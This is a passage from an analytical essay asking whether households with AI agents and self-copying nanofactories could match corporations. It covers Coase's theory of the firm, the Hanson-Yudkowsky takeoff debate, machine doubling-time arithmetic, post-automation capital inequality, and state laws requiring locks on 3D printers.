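He also gave some reasons for optimism. Producers would probably accept a large loss of efficiency in return for flexibility, since the trillionth identical widget earns little. Software might design machines far too complex for an engineer to design or fully understand. The origin of life suggests that chemistry may allow many self-copying systems. His main worry was that diamond-like materials leave a designer fewer options than biology has, so a small self-copying machine made of them might not be possible.

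In an email debate in *Geniebusters* (Burkhead, 1999), Lyle Burkhead argued that a system able to make anything, including copies of itself, would be as complex as an industrial economy. Billy Brown replied that a nanotechnology fabricator would be more like one automated factory, because it would not need thousands of plants for different kinds of goods. Making "anything" would then take a system the size of a small nation or a large city. Burkhead answered that other factories would have to make the fabricator's sealed chamber and computers, and a contractor would have to put up the building.

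Mark Gubrud, in a comment published by the Foresight Institute, objected that Burkhead "never calculates a number" and did not engage with Drexler's calculations. The criticism is fair, and without numbers the comparison with an economy is little more than an intuition. Burkhead also conceded that a fully automated machine could make a pre-defined set of products of moderate size. Drexler's proposal doesn't require a machine that can make every possible product. A pre-defined set might well include clothes, furniture and phones, which is enough for people to provide for themselves. To match corporations, they would need the set to keep growing as fast as the range of things corporations make.

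### Why specialists work in companies

People who need specialists could in principle hire them one at a time. Somebody with an idea for a new pump could pay a hydraulics engineer for a week, then a materials expert, then a tester. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, explained why people so often set up companies instead. Buyers in a market have to find out prices, negotiate contracts and enforce them. When these transaction costs are higher than the cost of having a manager direct the work, a company does the work itself.

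Suppose the pump takes forty jobs, and finding, bargaining with and checking on each specialist takes ten hours. The inventor would spend 400 hours, or ten working weeks, on arrangements. A manager whose company already employs those specialists might need an hour per job. The company has other costs, such as salaries for people waiting for work. According to *The nature of the firm*, AcaWiki's summary of Coase's article, organising costs also rise as a company's activities become more spread out and varied, which limits how large it can usefully grow.

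By Coase's reasoning, the telephone should make companies larger, because it lets managers direct people far away. But Dourado notes in *The Nature of the Firm* that technology also makes it easier to find prices and use markets, which should make companies smaller.

*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) reviews the work of the economist Oliver Williamson, who gave another reason for companies to do things themselves. A supplier might spend $2 million on a test rig that fits only one customer's pump. The customer can then demand a lower price, because the supplier can't use the rig for anyone else. A supplier who foresees this may refuse to build the rig. The customer can avoid the problem by owning the rig, but an individual may not have the money.

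Yochai Benkler's *Coase's Penguin, or Linux and the Nature of the Firm* describes a third way to coordinate work, besides markets and managed companies. In commons-based peer production, people choose their own tasks and share the results, with no need for prices or managers. Benkler extends Coase's reasoning to argue that peer production should emerge where it costs less than both alternatives.

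The best-known example is Linux, an operating system that Linus Torvalds started in 1991 and developed with the help of a scattered group of enthusiasts. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) treats it as a real case of volunteers beating some of the world's most powerful corporations, with the caveat that the usual story may be a bit stylised. It also finds that every successful project of this kind has some process for accepting or rejecting contributions, like peer review in science.

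Peer production weakens the claim that only a company can coordinate a complex design. Someone with a home fabricator could print a pump that thousands of volunteers had improved, and the volunteers could cheaply make and test prototypes. But they would have matched the corporation as a group, not individually. Someone who wanted a different pump would have to persuade the people who accept changes, or maintain a separate version without most of the volunteers' help.

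### What a takeoff would change

Hanson wrote that a home nanofactory would need AI "far more advanced than we presently possess". The AI would have to work out how to make a product from its design, check its quality, deal with waste and recover from errors. A takeoff would supply that AI. Hanson also expected software to improve slowly, and thought that single programs with broad common sense were a long way off. General-purpose language models are already some evidence against this view.

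Better AI would also cut the fixed costs that favour large sellers. If it made the bicycle's engineering 99 per cent cheaper, the $15 million would fall to $150,000. With crash tests and certification still at $5 million, the large company's bicycle would cost about $20 and the small company's about $67. If AI made the tests and certification 99 per cent cheaper too, the bicycles would cost $15.20 and $17, and the small company could easily survive. Its survival therefore depends largely on whether simulations can replace physical tests, and whether regulators accept the simulations.

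Burkhead thought AI engineers would refuse to work for a household. He imagined that he could lay a pipeline from his back yard to the Saudi oil fields if he had all of Exxon at his command. But Exxon wouldn't take his orders, and he saw no reason why a company of mite-sized robots with the same abilities would. He argued that robots that need detailed programming still require labour, and that robots that make their own decisions will expect pay.

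Something able to make decisions doesn't necessarily want money, although Burkhead called the link logical. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) note that AI agents, programs that act on somebody's behalf, get no satisfaction from pay and cost almost nothing to copy. Their users pay for computing power instead. Burkhead's doubt about obedience is harder to dismiss. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) compare training an AI agent to writing an incomplete contract, since developers can't spell out everything they want and can't be sure what the agent is pursuing. A household's AI engineers might work without wages and still not do quite what the household wanted.

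AI agents could also do much of the work that makes markets expensive to use, if they are reliable enough. In slides for *The Coasean Singularity?*, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) point out that many transaction costs are really labour costs. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to compare prices, negotiate, write contracts and check compliance very cheaply. An agent can bargain with many people at once, and can give someone who buys one house a decade the experience of someone who buys houses every day. The inventor might then finish the forty contracts for the pump in an afternoon.

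Customers would also have less need to buy a finished bundle from one company. *Going Headless?* (2026) applies this to companies that sell AI products for fields such as law and accounting. Customers used to buy a complete product because joining separate components cost more than the company's mark-up. Once agents can join the components, customers will pay mainly for the parts that are still hard to assemble. *Structural Dissolution* (2026) goes further, arguing that Coase's choice between firm and market assumes that separate people or organisations have to coordinate. If one AI system does all the work, that choice no longer arises, and a single person with such a system could do what used to require a company.

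Some reasons for having companies would probably remain. *The Headless Firm* (2026) suggests that easier coordination may make efficient companies smaller, but unevenly, because companies will still have reason to own assets that are specialised for one use. *Redrawing the AI Map* adds that somebody has to be able to defend an AI system's output and answer for it. A hospital that buys a pump wants someone to hold responsible if it fails, and an individual with few assets may not be able to take on that responsibility.

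Platforms could also prevent individuals from getting the full benefit. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that a customer brings from agents that a platform provides. The platform's agents may steer the customer towards whatever suits the platform. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, a published response to their paper, Rothschild warns that platforms could keep their market power by restricting how outside agents communicate with their own. The inventor's agent might then be unable to reach the best forty specialists, even if it could draft all forty contracts in an afternoon.

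Supporters of the coordination view can also reply that companies would have the same agents. An agent that can manage forty outside contractors can manage forty departments. Telephones helped managers direct more people, and AI could similarly help a company run more kinds of business than any management team can today. Hadfield and Koh consider the possibility that a few large firms would come to span many industries. Whether companies grow or shrink depends on whether AI lowers the cost of managing more than the cost of using markets, and nobody yet knows which cost will fall further. *The Coasean Singularity?* can't settle this for a takeoff, because it is mainly about digital markets and sets superintelligent AI aside.

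If individuals and companies have equally good agents, the number each can afford to run matters. Suppose developing a pump takes 10,000 agent-days and the work divides evenly. A person who can afford ten agents would need nearly three years, while a company with 10,000 could finish in a day and start on another pump. The company's lead would be smaller in practice, because real work doesn't divide that neatly and Shahidi and colleagues expect the returns to better agents to diminish eventually. But a thousand AI specialists working for one person would effectively be an organisation, and a company's remaining advantage would come mostly from being able to pay for more of them.

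## The case that capital and head starts keep large owners ahead

If a household's machines can copy themselves, a company's can too. Supporters of the capital view accept that machines may become very cheap and almost everyone may own some, but they expect whoever starts earlier or with more to stay ahead. The size of their lead depends mostly on how fast the machines multiply and what eventually stops their growth.

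### Groups that supply themselves

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether a small group with better technology could outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. In one, "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky asked why nobody had taken over the world with computers. Engineers use computers to design better computers, so one might expect a small lead to keep growing.

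His answer was partly that computer companies depend on too many outsiders. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, led a team that built software tools to help it build better tools. But the team had to buy chips from one company and electricity from another, and couldn't improve either. A group's improvements can build on one another only in the things it makes for itself.

A nanofactory would make far more of what its owners need, so they would hardly have to trade and could keep their discoveries secret while still growing. It would build with atoms, which Yudkowsky compared to an unlimited supply of perfectly machined spare parts, and if it could make solar cells, it would have energy too. Yudkowsky imagined 100 groups working on self-copying machines, with one succeeding a week before the rest. He cited a calculation by Freitas that some machines of this kind could spread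 across the Earth in two days, well within that one-week lead.

He didn't think a week's lead would be enough. The winners would also need weapons or surveillance systems, which somebody would have to design and debug. Self-copying would probably arrive gradually, too. A machine might make 25 per cent of itself, then 90 per cent, then 99 per cent, and still need an expensive chip from outside. By the time one country had machines that could copy themselves from whatever was lying around, others would have machines that could do it from prepared feedstock. So he was willing to believe that nanotechnology would develop smoothly, without any country or company getting a sudden advantage.

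Yudkowsky worried more about a group that could make its own researchers. His example was uploads, which are working copies of human brains that run on computers. Uploads running on computers built by nanofactories might think 10,000 times as fast as people. A team that had them 50 minutes before its rivals would gain nearly a year of research, and could use it to make the uploads even faster. He didn't expect this future, because he thought dangerous AI would arrive first. But fast AI researchers would give their owners the same kind of advantage.

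He also considered a laboratory that improves a battery by 50 per cent. At present this changes little for years, because somebody has to work out how to manufacture it. If everyone had nanofactories, whoever had the design could use the better battery at once, and Yudkowsky thought that news like this could start a military crisis. Instant manufacturing could help households, though, because they would get the better battery as soon as the company did, provided the company didn't keep the design to itself.

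### Whether a lead would leak away

Hanson thought Engelbart's team was close to an ideal test. In 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals, years before most of them had considered such things. By the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding, and its members dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought using computers to improve computers was too weak a loop to sustain itself. Both explanations fit what happened, so the example doesn't show which of them was right about a nanofactory.

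Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. A lead grows if winning once makes it easier to win again, or if someone can easily seize and defend a valuable resource. It shrinks if information leaks, or if competitors use common standards, need one another's products or own shares in one another. He thought farming and industry had produced less lopsided outcomes than some earlier transitions, mainly because information had become harder to keep secret. Yudkowsky agreed with the list but wanted to add how quickly a competitor can use its output to fuel its next round of growth.

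They disagreed more about trade. Besides his general argument about the division of labour, Hanson pointed out that a factory can be fully automatic without making everything on site, since different groups might each automate one part of production and ship the results to one another. Yudkowsky replied that computers rarely send hard calculations to distant specialised processors, even though sending data costs almost nothing. Hanson answered that computing and manufacturing were probably both well adapted to present conditions, and that nobody knew in which direction future conditions would change them.

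Hanson accepted that one group could become enormously rich if it made the last breakthrough needed for uploads when computers already cost far less to run than people cost to employ. He also accepted that a group that saw itself in a fight to the finish might refuse to cooperate and turn its lead into military power. He thought it would be far better for such groups to seek profits within a system of property and trade, where winners rarely hurt others much by spending what they gain. He warned that people who expect a fight to the finish may cause one.

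In his reply, Yudkowsky distinguished three cases. If progress is smooth, no competitor can take everything, even if competitors don't share their discoveries. If progress is steeper, one competitor pulls ahead through compound growth unless everyone shares. If progress comes in sudden jumps, one competitor may be able to take over even after years of sharing. He thought nanotechnology probably belonged in the second case and AI in the third.

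In the middle case, a lot depends on what companies share. If a company sells households furniture designs but keeps its best designs for new machines to itself, it makes people comfortable but does little to help them catch up. Hanson's historical examples are all technologies that leaked, and leaks would help households too. But even the leaders in those examples needed outside factories, so the examples are weaker evidence about machines that don't need them.

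### How fast the machines might multiply

Forethought estimates that once robots could do all the physical work, they would take about a year to double their numbers for the first time, assuming today's physical technology and plentiful AI to run everything. The doubling time depends on the whole system of factories, machines and infrastructure, because a single robot probably couldn't copy itself.

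Forethought's note reaches its conclusion in two ways. The first compares what factories produce with what they are worth. US manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all of that output had been new plant and machinery, the stock would have doubled in a little over two years. (The note gives both figures in billions, but they must be trillions, since US GDP was about $26 trillion that year and manufacturing made up roughly a tenth of it. The ratio is the same either way.)

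Forethought then adjusts this estimate to account for complex factories often taking more than a year to build and human workers making up roughly half the cost of producing machinery. But automatic factories could run all night, and better management by AI might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which lowers the estimate to about a year or less. The method counts a dollar of bread the same as a dollar of machine tools, so it assumes that the economy can switch much of its capacity to making machines.

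The other route asks how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself:

- A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year.
- A robot that works day and night does three times as much, and good AI control doubles that again, so its work is worth about $240,000 a year.
- A robot costs about $100,000, so it pays for itself in five months.

But a robot's price covers only the use of existing factories, and robots that doubled in number every few months would need new ones. Building those in weeks would also be very expensive. Forethought therefore lengthens its estimate to between one and two years, then shortens it to about a year because AI would replace the people who design robots and manage their production. It gives this method less weight than the one based on factories.

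These figures are rough, and in one place Forethought writes "a few years" instead of one year. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high.

Forethought uses biology to estimate the fastest possible doubling time. Some bacteria double in hours but are probably too simple to build complicated machines. Fruit flies have brains and can double in days, and rats take about six weeks. Forethought concludes that days or weeks is a reasonable limit. The comparison favors robots in one respect, because flies and rats eat food that other organisms have already made, while robots would have to mine and refine their own materials.

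Forethought also checks whether robots could start doubling that fast before the Earth ran out of energy for them. Five per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power 100 trillion robots that each used as much energy as a human body. That is a billion times the number of humanoid robots built so far. If costs fell with production roughly as they have in other industries, the doubling time would drop to a few days on Forethought's cautious assumption, a few hours on its middle one and less than a second on its most aggressive one. The last result is absurd, which suggests that the cost trends are unreliable over such a long range. Drexler's proposed doubling time of under three hours and the ten hours implied by Freitas's household machine are both shorter than the limit based on animals.

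### Why equal growth leaves the gap unchanged

Suppose an owner uses all of their machines to make more machines. If K(0) is the mass of machines at the start and T is the doubling time, the mass after a time t is

K(t) = K(0) × 2^(t/T)

If a company's stock and a person's stock have the same doubling time T, both grow by a factor of 2^(t/T) over time t, so the ratio between them stays constant.

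Suppose a person has a 10 kg machine and a company has 1,000,000 kg of them, which is 100,000 times as much. After both double their stock ten times, the person has about ten tonnes and the company has about a million tonnes. The person has about a thousand times as much as before, but the company still has 100,000 times as much as the person.

The person needs about 16.6 doublings to reach the company's starting size, because 2^16.6 is about 100,000. That takes about a week if machines double every ten hours, and about 17 years if they double every year. But the person only catches up if the company has stopped growing in the meantime.

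By the same formula, if two owners have identical machines but one has a head start of time L, that owner will always have 2^(L/T) times as many machines as the other.

| Doubling time | Time for 10 kg to become 1,000,000 kg | Effect of starting one week earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 7 days | about 114,000 times as many machines |
| 1 week | 4 months | twice as many |
| 6 weeks | 2 years | 12 per cent more |
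| 1 year | 17 years | 1.3 per cent more |

At Forethought's starting speed, a company gains very little from a week's lead, but a lead of several years would matter much more. At the speed of Freitas's machine, a week's lead is worth about as much as the whole difference between the person and the company in the example. So it matters whether slow robot factories come before fast nanofactories. If they do, large owners could build up their stocks for years and keep the same ratio to individuals' stocks when fast growth begins.

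Small differences in growth rate compound. If a company's machines double in number every 0.9 years and a person's double every year, the ratio of the company's machines to the person's doubles every nine years (because 1/0.9 − 1/1 = 1/9). After 90 years, that ratio would be about a thousand times its starting value. With doubling times of nine and ten hours, it would double every 90 hours.

Household consumption could cause a difference like that. Suppose both owners have machines that can double in 0.9 years, but the person uses a tenth of their machine time to make food, clothes and furniture. The person's stock then doubles only once a year. But a family's needs don't have to grow with its machines. In Freitas's example, a family of four could live on what one machine makes in half its time. Once the family has a thousand machines, the same goods take only 0.05 per cent of their time,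 so the handicap nearly disappears unless the family starts wanting a lot more. Companies don't reinvest everything either, since most have to pay shareholders and taxes.

The small owner might also have faster machines. If the person's machines doubled every 0.9 years and the company's doubled every year, the gap would close in about 150 years. If the doubling times were nine and ten hours, it would close in about two months. The company would probably notice before then and copy the better design, buy it or have its own engineers improve on it. A person needs a lasting advantage to overtake a much larger owner, and a faster machine is unlikely to provide one if designs leak as easily as Hanson expected.

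### What happens when something runs out

Growth like this can't last long. Machines that began at 10 kg and doubled every ten hours would outweigh the Earth in 33 days. Long before then, their owners would run out of feedstock, energy, land or capacity to shed waste heat. After that, an owner's share of production depends on how much of the scarce resource they control, and a faster doubling time doesn't increase it.

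Heat could be the first limit on nanomachinery. Freitas's limit of about 10 kg of active nanomachinery per person, or one household machine each, comes to 80 million tonnes for eight billion people. Without rules about who could use this allowance, whoever grew first would take most of it. A company that started with 1,000 tonnes of nanomachinery and doubled that amount every ten hours could use up the allowance in just under a week.

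If everyone got an equal quota of 10 kg of machines that they couldn't sell or rent out, nobody could have more machines than anyone else. This would bring people closer to equality than the machines would by themselves. People would still need to pool their machines for large jobs. A single household machine would take more than 11,000 years to print the parts for a 100,000-tonne ship, but a million people's machines could print them in 100 hours. A company could organise this only if its members joined without being paid for their quotas, since paying them would amount to renting. An enterprise with 1,000,000 kg of machines would need the quotas of 100,000 people.

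If people can trade their quotas, however, a family of four could rent out three of its four machines for income. By Freitas's figures, the fourth could make everything the family needs in half its time. If every family rented out three quarters of its machines to companies, the companies would control 60 million tonnes of nanomachinery, three quarters of the world's total. People would still own the quotas and could provide for themselves, but companies would have nearly all the capacity for large projects. If families could sell their quotas outright, some would, and their children would then start with no machines to rent out.

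The limit might be much higher than Freitas thought. Forethought's 100 trillion robots would be about 12,500 for every person alive. Its figure is higher partly because its robots would run on sunlight, most of which would have warmed the Earth anyway, whereas burning fuel adds new heat. But if sunlight is the limit, whoever owns the most space for solar panels has the advantage. A person with one acre could not match a company with a million, however quickly either could build machines.

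### Who would own the companies

A person could also share in a company's growth by buying part of it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay from the end of 2025, Trammell and Patel consider who would do so after AI and robots can replace human work. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that inequality tends to keep growing unless governments redistribute a lot of wealth or some shock destroys it.

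Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about past inequality. When rich people accumulated more capital, each extra piece earned less, because tools are of little use without workers to use them. Workers, meanwhile, earned more because each had more equipment. This limited how much inequality could grow from saving alone. But a robot that doesn't need a worker stays useful however many others there are, so Trammell and Patel expect this limit to disappear once robots can do everything, with almost all income going to the robots' owners.

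Ownership is already very unequal. Economists measure this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and they estimate more than 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of the public shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1 per cent. That poorest half has about half its wealth in property, mostly homes, which do not help make robots.

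In their account, inequality of income would stop growing after full automation if four things were true of everyone:

- They pay the same tax rate.
- They suffer no shocks to their wealth.
- They save the same fraction of their income.
- They earn the same return on their investments.

Even then, inequality would settle at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95. The highest recorded for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. These conditions in effect give everyone's wealth the same doubling time, which preserves any initial gaps.

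Trammell and Patel expect inequality to spiral upwards, because rich people tend to save more and some of the best investments are open only to them. New companies often grow fastest while they are still private, when most people can't buy shares. Private firms held 8 per cent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now, partly because more of a company's value lies in technology it wants to keep secret. AI might make it easier to value such companies or to pool small savings, but Trammell and Patel doubt that this would close the gap completely.

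Today, a poor person can catch up a little by working and saving, and a poor country can grow by giving its workers better equipment. Neither would work if nobody needed workers. Income from natural resources wouldn't help many poor countries catch up soon, because resource owners receive only about 5 per cent of the world's income. Trammell and Patel think this share could eventually approach 100 per cent, but only once solar panels and robot factories fill the world.

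They conclude that a global tax on capital, with higher rates for richer people, is essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. The tax has to be global because investors can move their capital. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, the investor can reinvest all returns in the other. At a return of 5 per cent a year, it takes around a decade to hold twice as much there. At 100 per cent, it takes less than a year. The tax seems necessary because growth is fast, but fast growth also makes it harder to collect.

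### Objections to the inequality spiral

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that owners of capital may receive a much larger share of income but doubts that they will receive all of it. That would require either machines that are perfect substitutes for people in every task or capital that keeps growing without limit. Investors keep adding capital only while the return compensates them for waiting to spend and for the value their machines lose. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year because better models replace it, and investors want another 3 per cent, then each new machine must earn at least 33 per cent a year. At some point it probably won't, especially if land or energy runs short, and capital will stop growing.

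If so, people will still earn wages, perhaps 20 or 30 per cent of all income. This would matter a great deal to someone who starts with no capital, since they could save up for a first machine or some shares. But nothing in Albrecht's model brings a small owner closer to a large one once growth stops, so they can stay at different sizes indefinitely.

Albrecht also thinks that taxing capital would hurt workers before full automation. If the tax reduces the return on saving, people save less and companies have less equipment, which lowers wages. thezvi, in *Dos Capital*, replies that this misses the point, because Trammell and Patel are asking about a world in which machines have already replaced workers. The two sides seem to be discussing different periods. A household that wants to buy machines during the transition should worry about the lower wages Albrecht describes. If it still has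 no capital when the transition ends, it should worry about Trammell and Patel's spiral.

Trammell and Patel updated their essay in January 2026 to clarify that full automation means capital is abundant and technology can provide every good and service, or a close substitute, without human labour. People might still work, and their wages might even be high. They also discussed a flat tax on consumption, with the proceeds shared equally. It wouldn't discourage saving, but in the long run it would still allow a few people to end up with all the capital. The tax could therefore pay for everyone's comfort without making anyone else as powerful as the largest owners.

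Ben Thompson raises a different objection in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* (2026). He finds it odd to suppose that AI could become so capable yet remain under human control and today's property law. He would expect people's ideas about property to change a lot if everything became abundant. thezvi agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions, but doubts those assumptions even more strongly. If AI systems can own property, he expects them to make the best investments and end up with nearly everything. If human owners stay in charge, he sees no reason to assume anyone will respect their claims forever, particularly when people already propose to tax them heavily.

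These doubts weaken the capital view's forecast that present owners will keep their lead, but they do little to show that individuals could match corporations. If AI systems own the machines, neither households nor today's shareholders will match those systems. If governments seize property, a household's 10 kg machine is in principle no safer than a company's million kilograms of machinery, though governments may have less reason to take it.

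Thompson also expects people to keep finding work. In 1810, 81 per cent of the US population worked in farming. Two hundred years later only 1 per cent did, and most of the rest had moved into jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. He thinks people will keep paying for some things because other people made them. In a 2026 interview with Patel, Alex Imas, the director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, described an experiment that supports this. People paid much more for a one-off art print made by a person than for one made by an AI. The price of the human print fell a lot when there were 500 copies, but the price of the AI print stayed the same.

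Trammell answered in the same interview with an example from medieval Mongolia. An economist there might have predicted that people would soon have all the yurts, yogurt and horses they wanted and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented far more things to buy, and they still spend only a tiny share of their money on singers. So human work may keep its appeal and still earn too small a share of income for workers to accumulate much capital. Imas pointed out that nobody has the data to say which effect will be larger.

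### How much the gap would matter

Levellers can accept all this arithmetic and still ask what a large owner gains from having more machines. Someone with 100,000 household machines can't wear 100,000 coats, and beyond some level, more capital may add very little comfort or security. In that case, a ratio of 100,000 to one could last forever without making much difference to most people's lives.

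It is easiest to believe that large owners staying ahead wouldn't matter when the concern is material comfort. thezvi would happily accept a future in which he had a thousand times as much as now and nobody he loved aged or died, even if other people owned galaxies. Thompson asks why it would matter who owned the robots if they met everyone's material desires. He also thinks people judge their lives by comparison with others, which would explain why some might still be unhappy. But according to thezvi, Patel finds it hard to justify a future in which some people's heirs own galaxies, even if everyone else has $10 million a year.

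People seem to run out of uses for some kinds of capital, but demand can level off for decades and then rise again. In the interview with Patel, Trammell suggested reading Moore's law, the steady fall in the cost of computing, as a sign that the value of computing halves every 18 months. The number of transistors has grown perhaps a trillionfold, yet the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen. AI then gave people new uses for computing, and Patel noted that a popular AI chip now costs more to rent than it did three years ago.

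Trammell also pointed out that people differ in how soon they have enough. Those who are satisfied early stop saving, while those who never are keep reinvesting and end up with most of the wealth. Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who could take his money out of Meta and spend it but would rather have the company build more data centres. If Trammell is right, a contented household would let the gap widen because it didn't mind. That is a sensible choice for the household, but it lets people who want more decide what happens to everything else.

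Security is harder. If defence takes far fewer resources than attack, as Buterin hopes, individuals don't need as many weapons as a company. But a company with 100,000 times as many machines as a person could use 1 per cent of them in an attack and still have a thousand times as many as that person owns. The person would need a defence that takes very few resources, or else laws and allies. Trammell and Patel suggest that people could keep some political power after their work stopped being useful, because many of them could still do great damage. The researcher Jan Kulveit thinks people will lose that ability too and that their threats will stop working, and thezvi agrees.

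Wealth also buys advantages that some people can gain only if others lose them. If one side in an election or a lawsuit spends more, the other side's money becomes less effective, even if that side has plenty. thezvi doesn't mind inequality in itself but worries that wealth turns into power in this way. The levellers' answer therefore works well for self-provision but badly for equal power, because someone who needs nothing from a company may still have to live under rules that the company paid for.

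Some scarce things would stay affordable for a while. Trammell and Patel expect the very rich to bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach and to ignore the million or so houses around Kansas City. They put the price of Montana pasture at about $920 an acre. By Freitas's figures, the sunlight on one acre could supply the energy for several families' goods, so land for a self-sufficient household is still fairly cheap. A family that buys its acre now won't have to outbid anyone later, but if companies start covering the rest of Montana with solar panels, the family will owe property tax on what the acre is worth to those companies.

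## The case that personal machines would be sold with limits

The capital view mostly assumes that a household can buy the same machine as a company but owns fewer of them. Supporters of the restriction view expect companies to get less restricted versions of the machine, or licences that households can't obtain.

### Why sellers and governments might both want locks

The household nanofactory could supply nearly all of a family's goods, but Freitas assumed that its owner could not use it to make weapons, other contraband or more nanofactories.

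Freitas's commercial reason for limits is that a company may not sell many self-copying machines, because the first buyers can supply everyone else. The machines would also undercut nearly every other manufacturer. He thought it unreasonable to expect investors to pay for developing such a machine and then let people use it freely.

He compared it with farming, where crops copy themselves and have become cheap commodities. Big agricultural companies survive partly by selling farmers new seed each season, and the law has helped them. Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, grew soybeans with a genetic trait that Monsanto had patented, and saved some of each crop to plant again. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he had infringed the patent, because buying a patented seed doesn't give the buyer a right to make more.

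So a company can profit from a product that copies itself if the law limits the copying. Freitas went too far when he wrote that a self-copying machine would have no economic value to manufacturers, but the soybean case supports his prediction that they would fight to control it.

Some people who could build nanofactories would not want to sell them, though. Bowyer, for example, wanted people to copy his self-copying printer freely. If ten groups can build nanofactories and nine install locks, people need only one unlocked machine from the tenth. A takeoff would probably increase the number of groups able to build one, so the prediction that personal machines would be sold with limits depends heavily on governments.

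Freitas thought governments of all types would want to stop their citizens from making locally banned items, and would cooperate across borders to do so. He also feared runaway replicators, machines that spread by copying themselves from materials around them. A nanofactory that made its own feedstock from the air would be uncomfortably similar to one. He expected authorities to allow such systems only in closely watched facilities, and perhaps to treat building one without permission as terrorism.

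That rule would probably outlaw Clemmensen's household, which leaves the economy by living on sunlight and local material. Freitas's family buys piped gas instead. It can still make its own goods, but whoever controls the pipe can cut off the gas.

Freitas also thought authorities would very probably restrict or monitor what people made, and might even publish the records. In another version, companies would give nanofactories away and charge a subscription for designs, much as phone companies gave away handsets. This would work only if the companies kept complete control of the designs.

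### A nanofactory that builds only approved products

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a research and advocacy group, wanted similar restrictions for safety reasons. Its founders, Phoenix and Treder, proposed a fairly large, self-contained nanofactory under central control in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (2003). They argued that it would pose no inherent danger, so people could use it widely.

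*Using nanotechnology safely* (2008), a blog post that sets out the same plan, describes a machine that makes only approved products. The simplest version has a fixed list of safe designs. For example, its owner could make a good chair but could not change the height of the seat.

A more useful machine would accept new designs after someone had approved them. If a million people each submitted one design a month, and each design took an hour to check, the work would require more than 6,000 full-time reviewers. AI could do much of this work after a takeoff, but someone would still have to decide what it should reject.

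Phoenix and Treder also warned against withholding the technology. They thought unmet demand would virtually guarantee an uncontrollable black market. A second, independent project to build a nanofactory would be much easier than the first, and much more dangerous. They therefore wanted the first nanofactory to be widely available, so fewer people would have a reason to develop their own. Their plan lets people provide for themselves partly to keep them from seeking equal capability.

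The lock would have to be extraordinarily reliable because, as the blog post points out, anyone who got past it could build an unrestricted nanofactory and hand out copies. If households owned 100 million machines and the lock failed on one in a million, there would be 100 failures, and a single one could be enough for unrestricted copies to spread.

A safety lock could let a nanofactory make exact copies of itself, each with the same lock. This would satisfy a regulator who worried only about weapons, but it would ruin a company that sold nanofactories. Governments that banned all copying would be protecting sellers as well as the public, unless they had another reason to limit the number of machines, such as Freitas's worry about waste heat.

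### What each kind of limit would block

A technical lock prevents a machine from making certain products. If the lock excludes only weapons and new nanofactories, a household can still provide for itself and keeps equal capability for everything else. But it has little hope of equal power. By Freitas's figures, the owner of an unlocked machine could make a million more from about $7 million of feedstock. The owner of a locked machine would have to buy them at $4,400 each, or $4.4 billion in total. The manufacturer, which can build one for $10, would have an enormous advantage over households and other companies.

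Patents and licences can make it illegal to make a product without permission, even if a personal machine is able to make it. In the United States, a person can infringe a patent by making something for their own use. British law exempts private, non-commercial acts, so a British family could print a patented pump for its garden but could not sell one. Patents generally last 20 years, so households could provide for themselves with older designs and would get equal capability after a delay. If a takeoff packs decades of progress into a few years, a 20-year delay will leave them much further behind than it does now. They would also lack equal power, because they couldn't sell improved versions of products still under patent.

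Criminal law punishes people for what they make or possess, whatever machine they use. It would rarely stop families from making what they need, since few need anything illegal. But it prevents households from matching companies wherever a company can get a licence to make something and a household can't.

### Printed guns

American states have begun to use all these methods except patents to restrict 3D-printed guns. Supporters of the new rules cite cases such as that of an 18-year-old in San Jose who, according to Everytown's *Leading the Way*, had 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in his bedroom.

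| State measure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Locks on new printers and milling machines; gun files; making some printed guns | Signed 27 May 2026; lock rules not yet written |
| California AB 2047 | Locks on new 3D printers | Signed 26 September 2026; waits for an industry standard |
| Washington HB 2320 | Making guns and parts with printers or milling machines; gun files | Signed 24 March 2026; took effect 1 July |
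| Washington HB 2321 | Locks on new 3D printers from July 2027 | Died 12 March 2026 |
| Colorado HB 1144 | Making guns and some components with printers or milling machines | Signed 4 May 2026; took effect 1 July |

New York's lock would check each design file and keep the printer from starting if the file would produce a gun or an illegal gun part. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA*, a group of experts must first recommend standards, and the state then has nine months to issue rules. Consumer Rights Wiki's *New York 3D printer blocking technology mandate* puts the start of the sales ban a year after that. If every step takes the full time allowed, the ban would begin in 2029. If the experts decide such locks aren't feasible, the state doesn't have to issue any rules.

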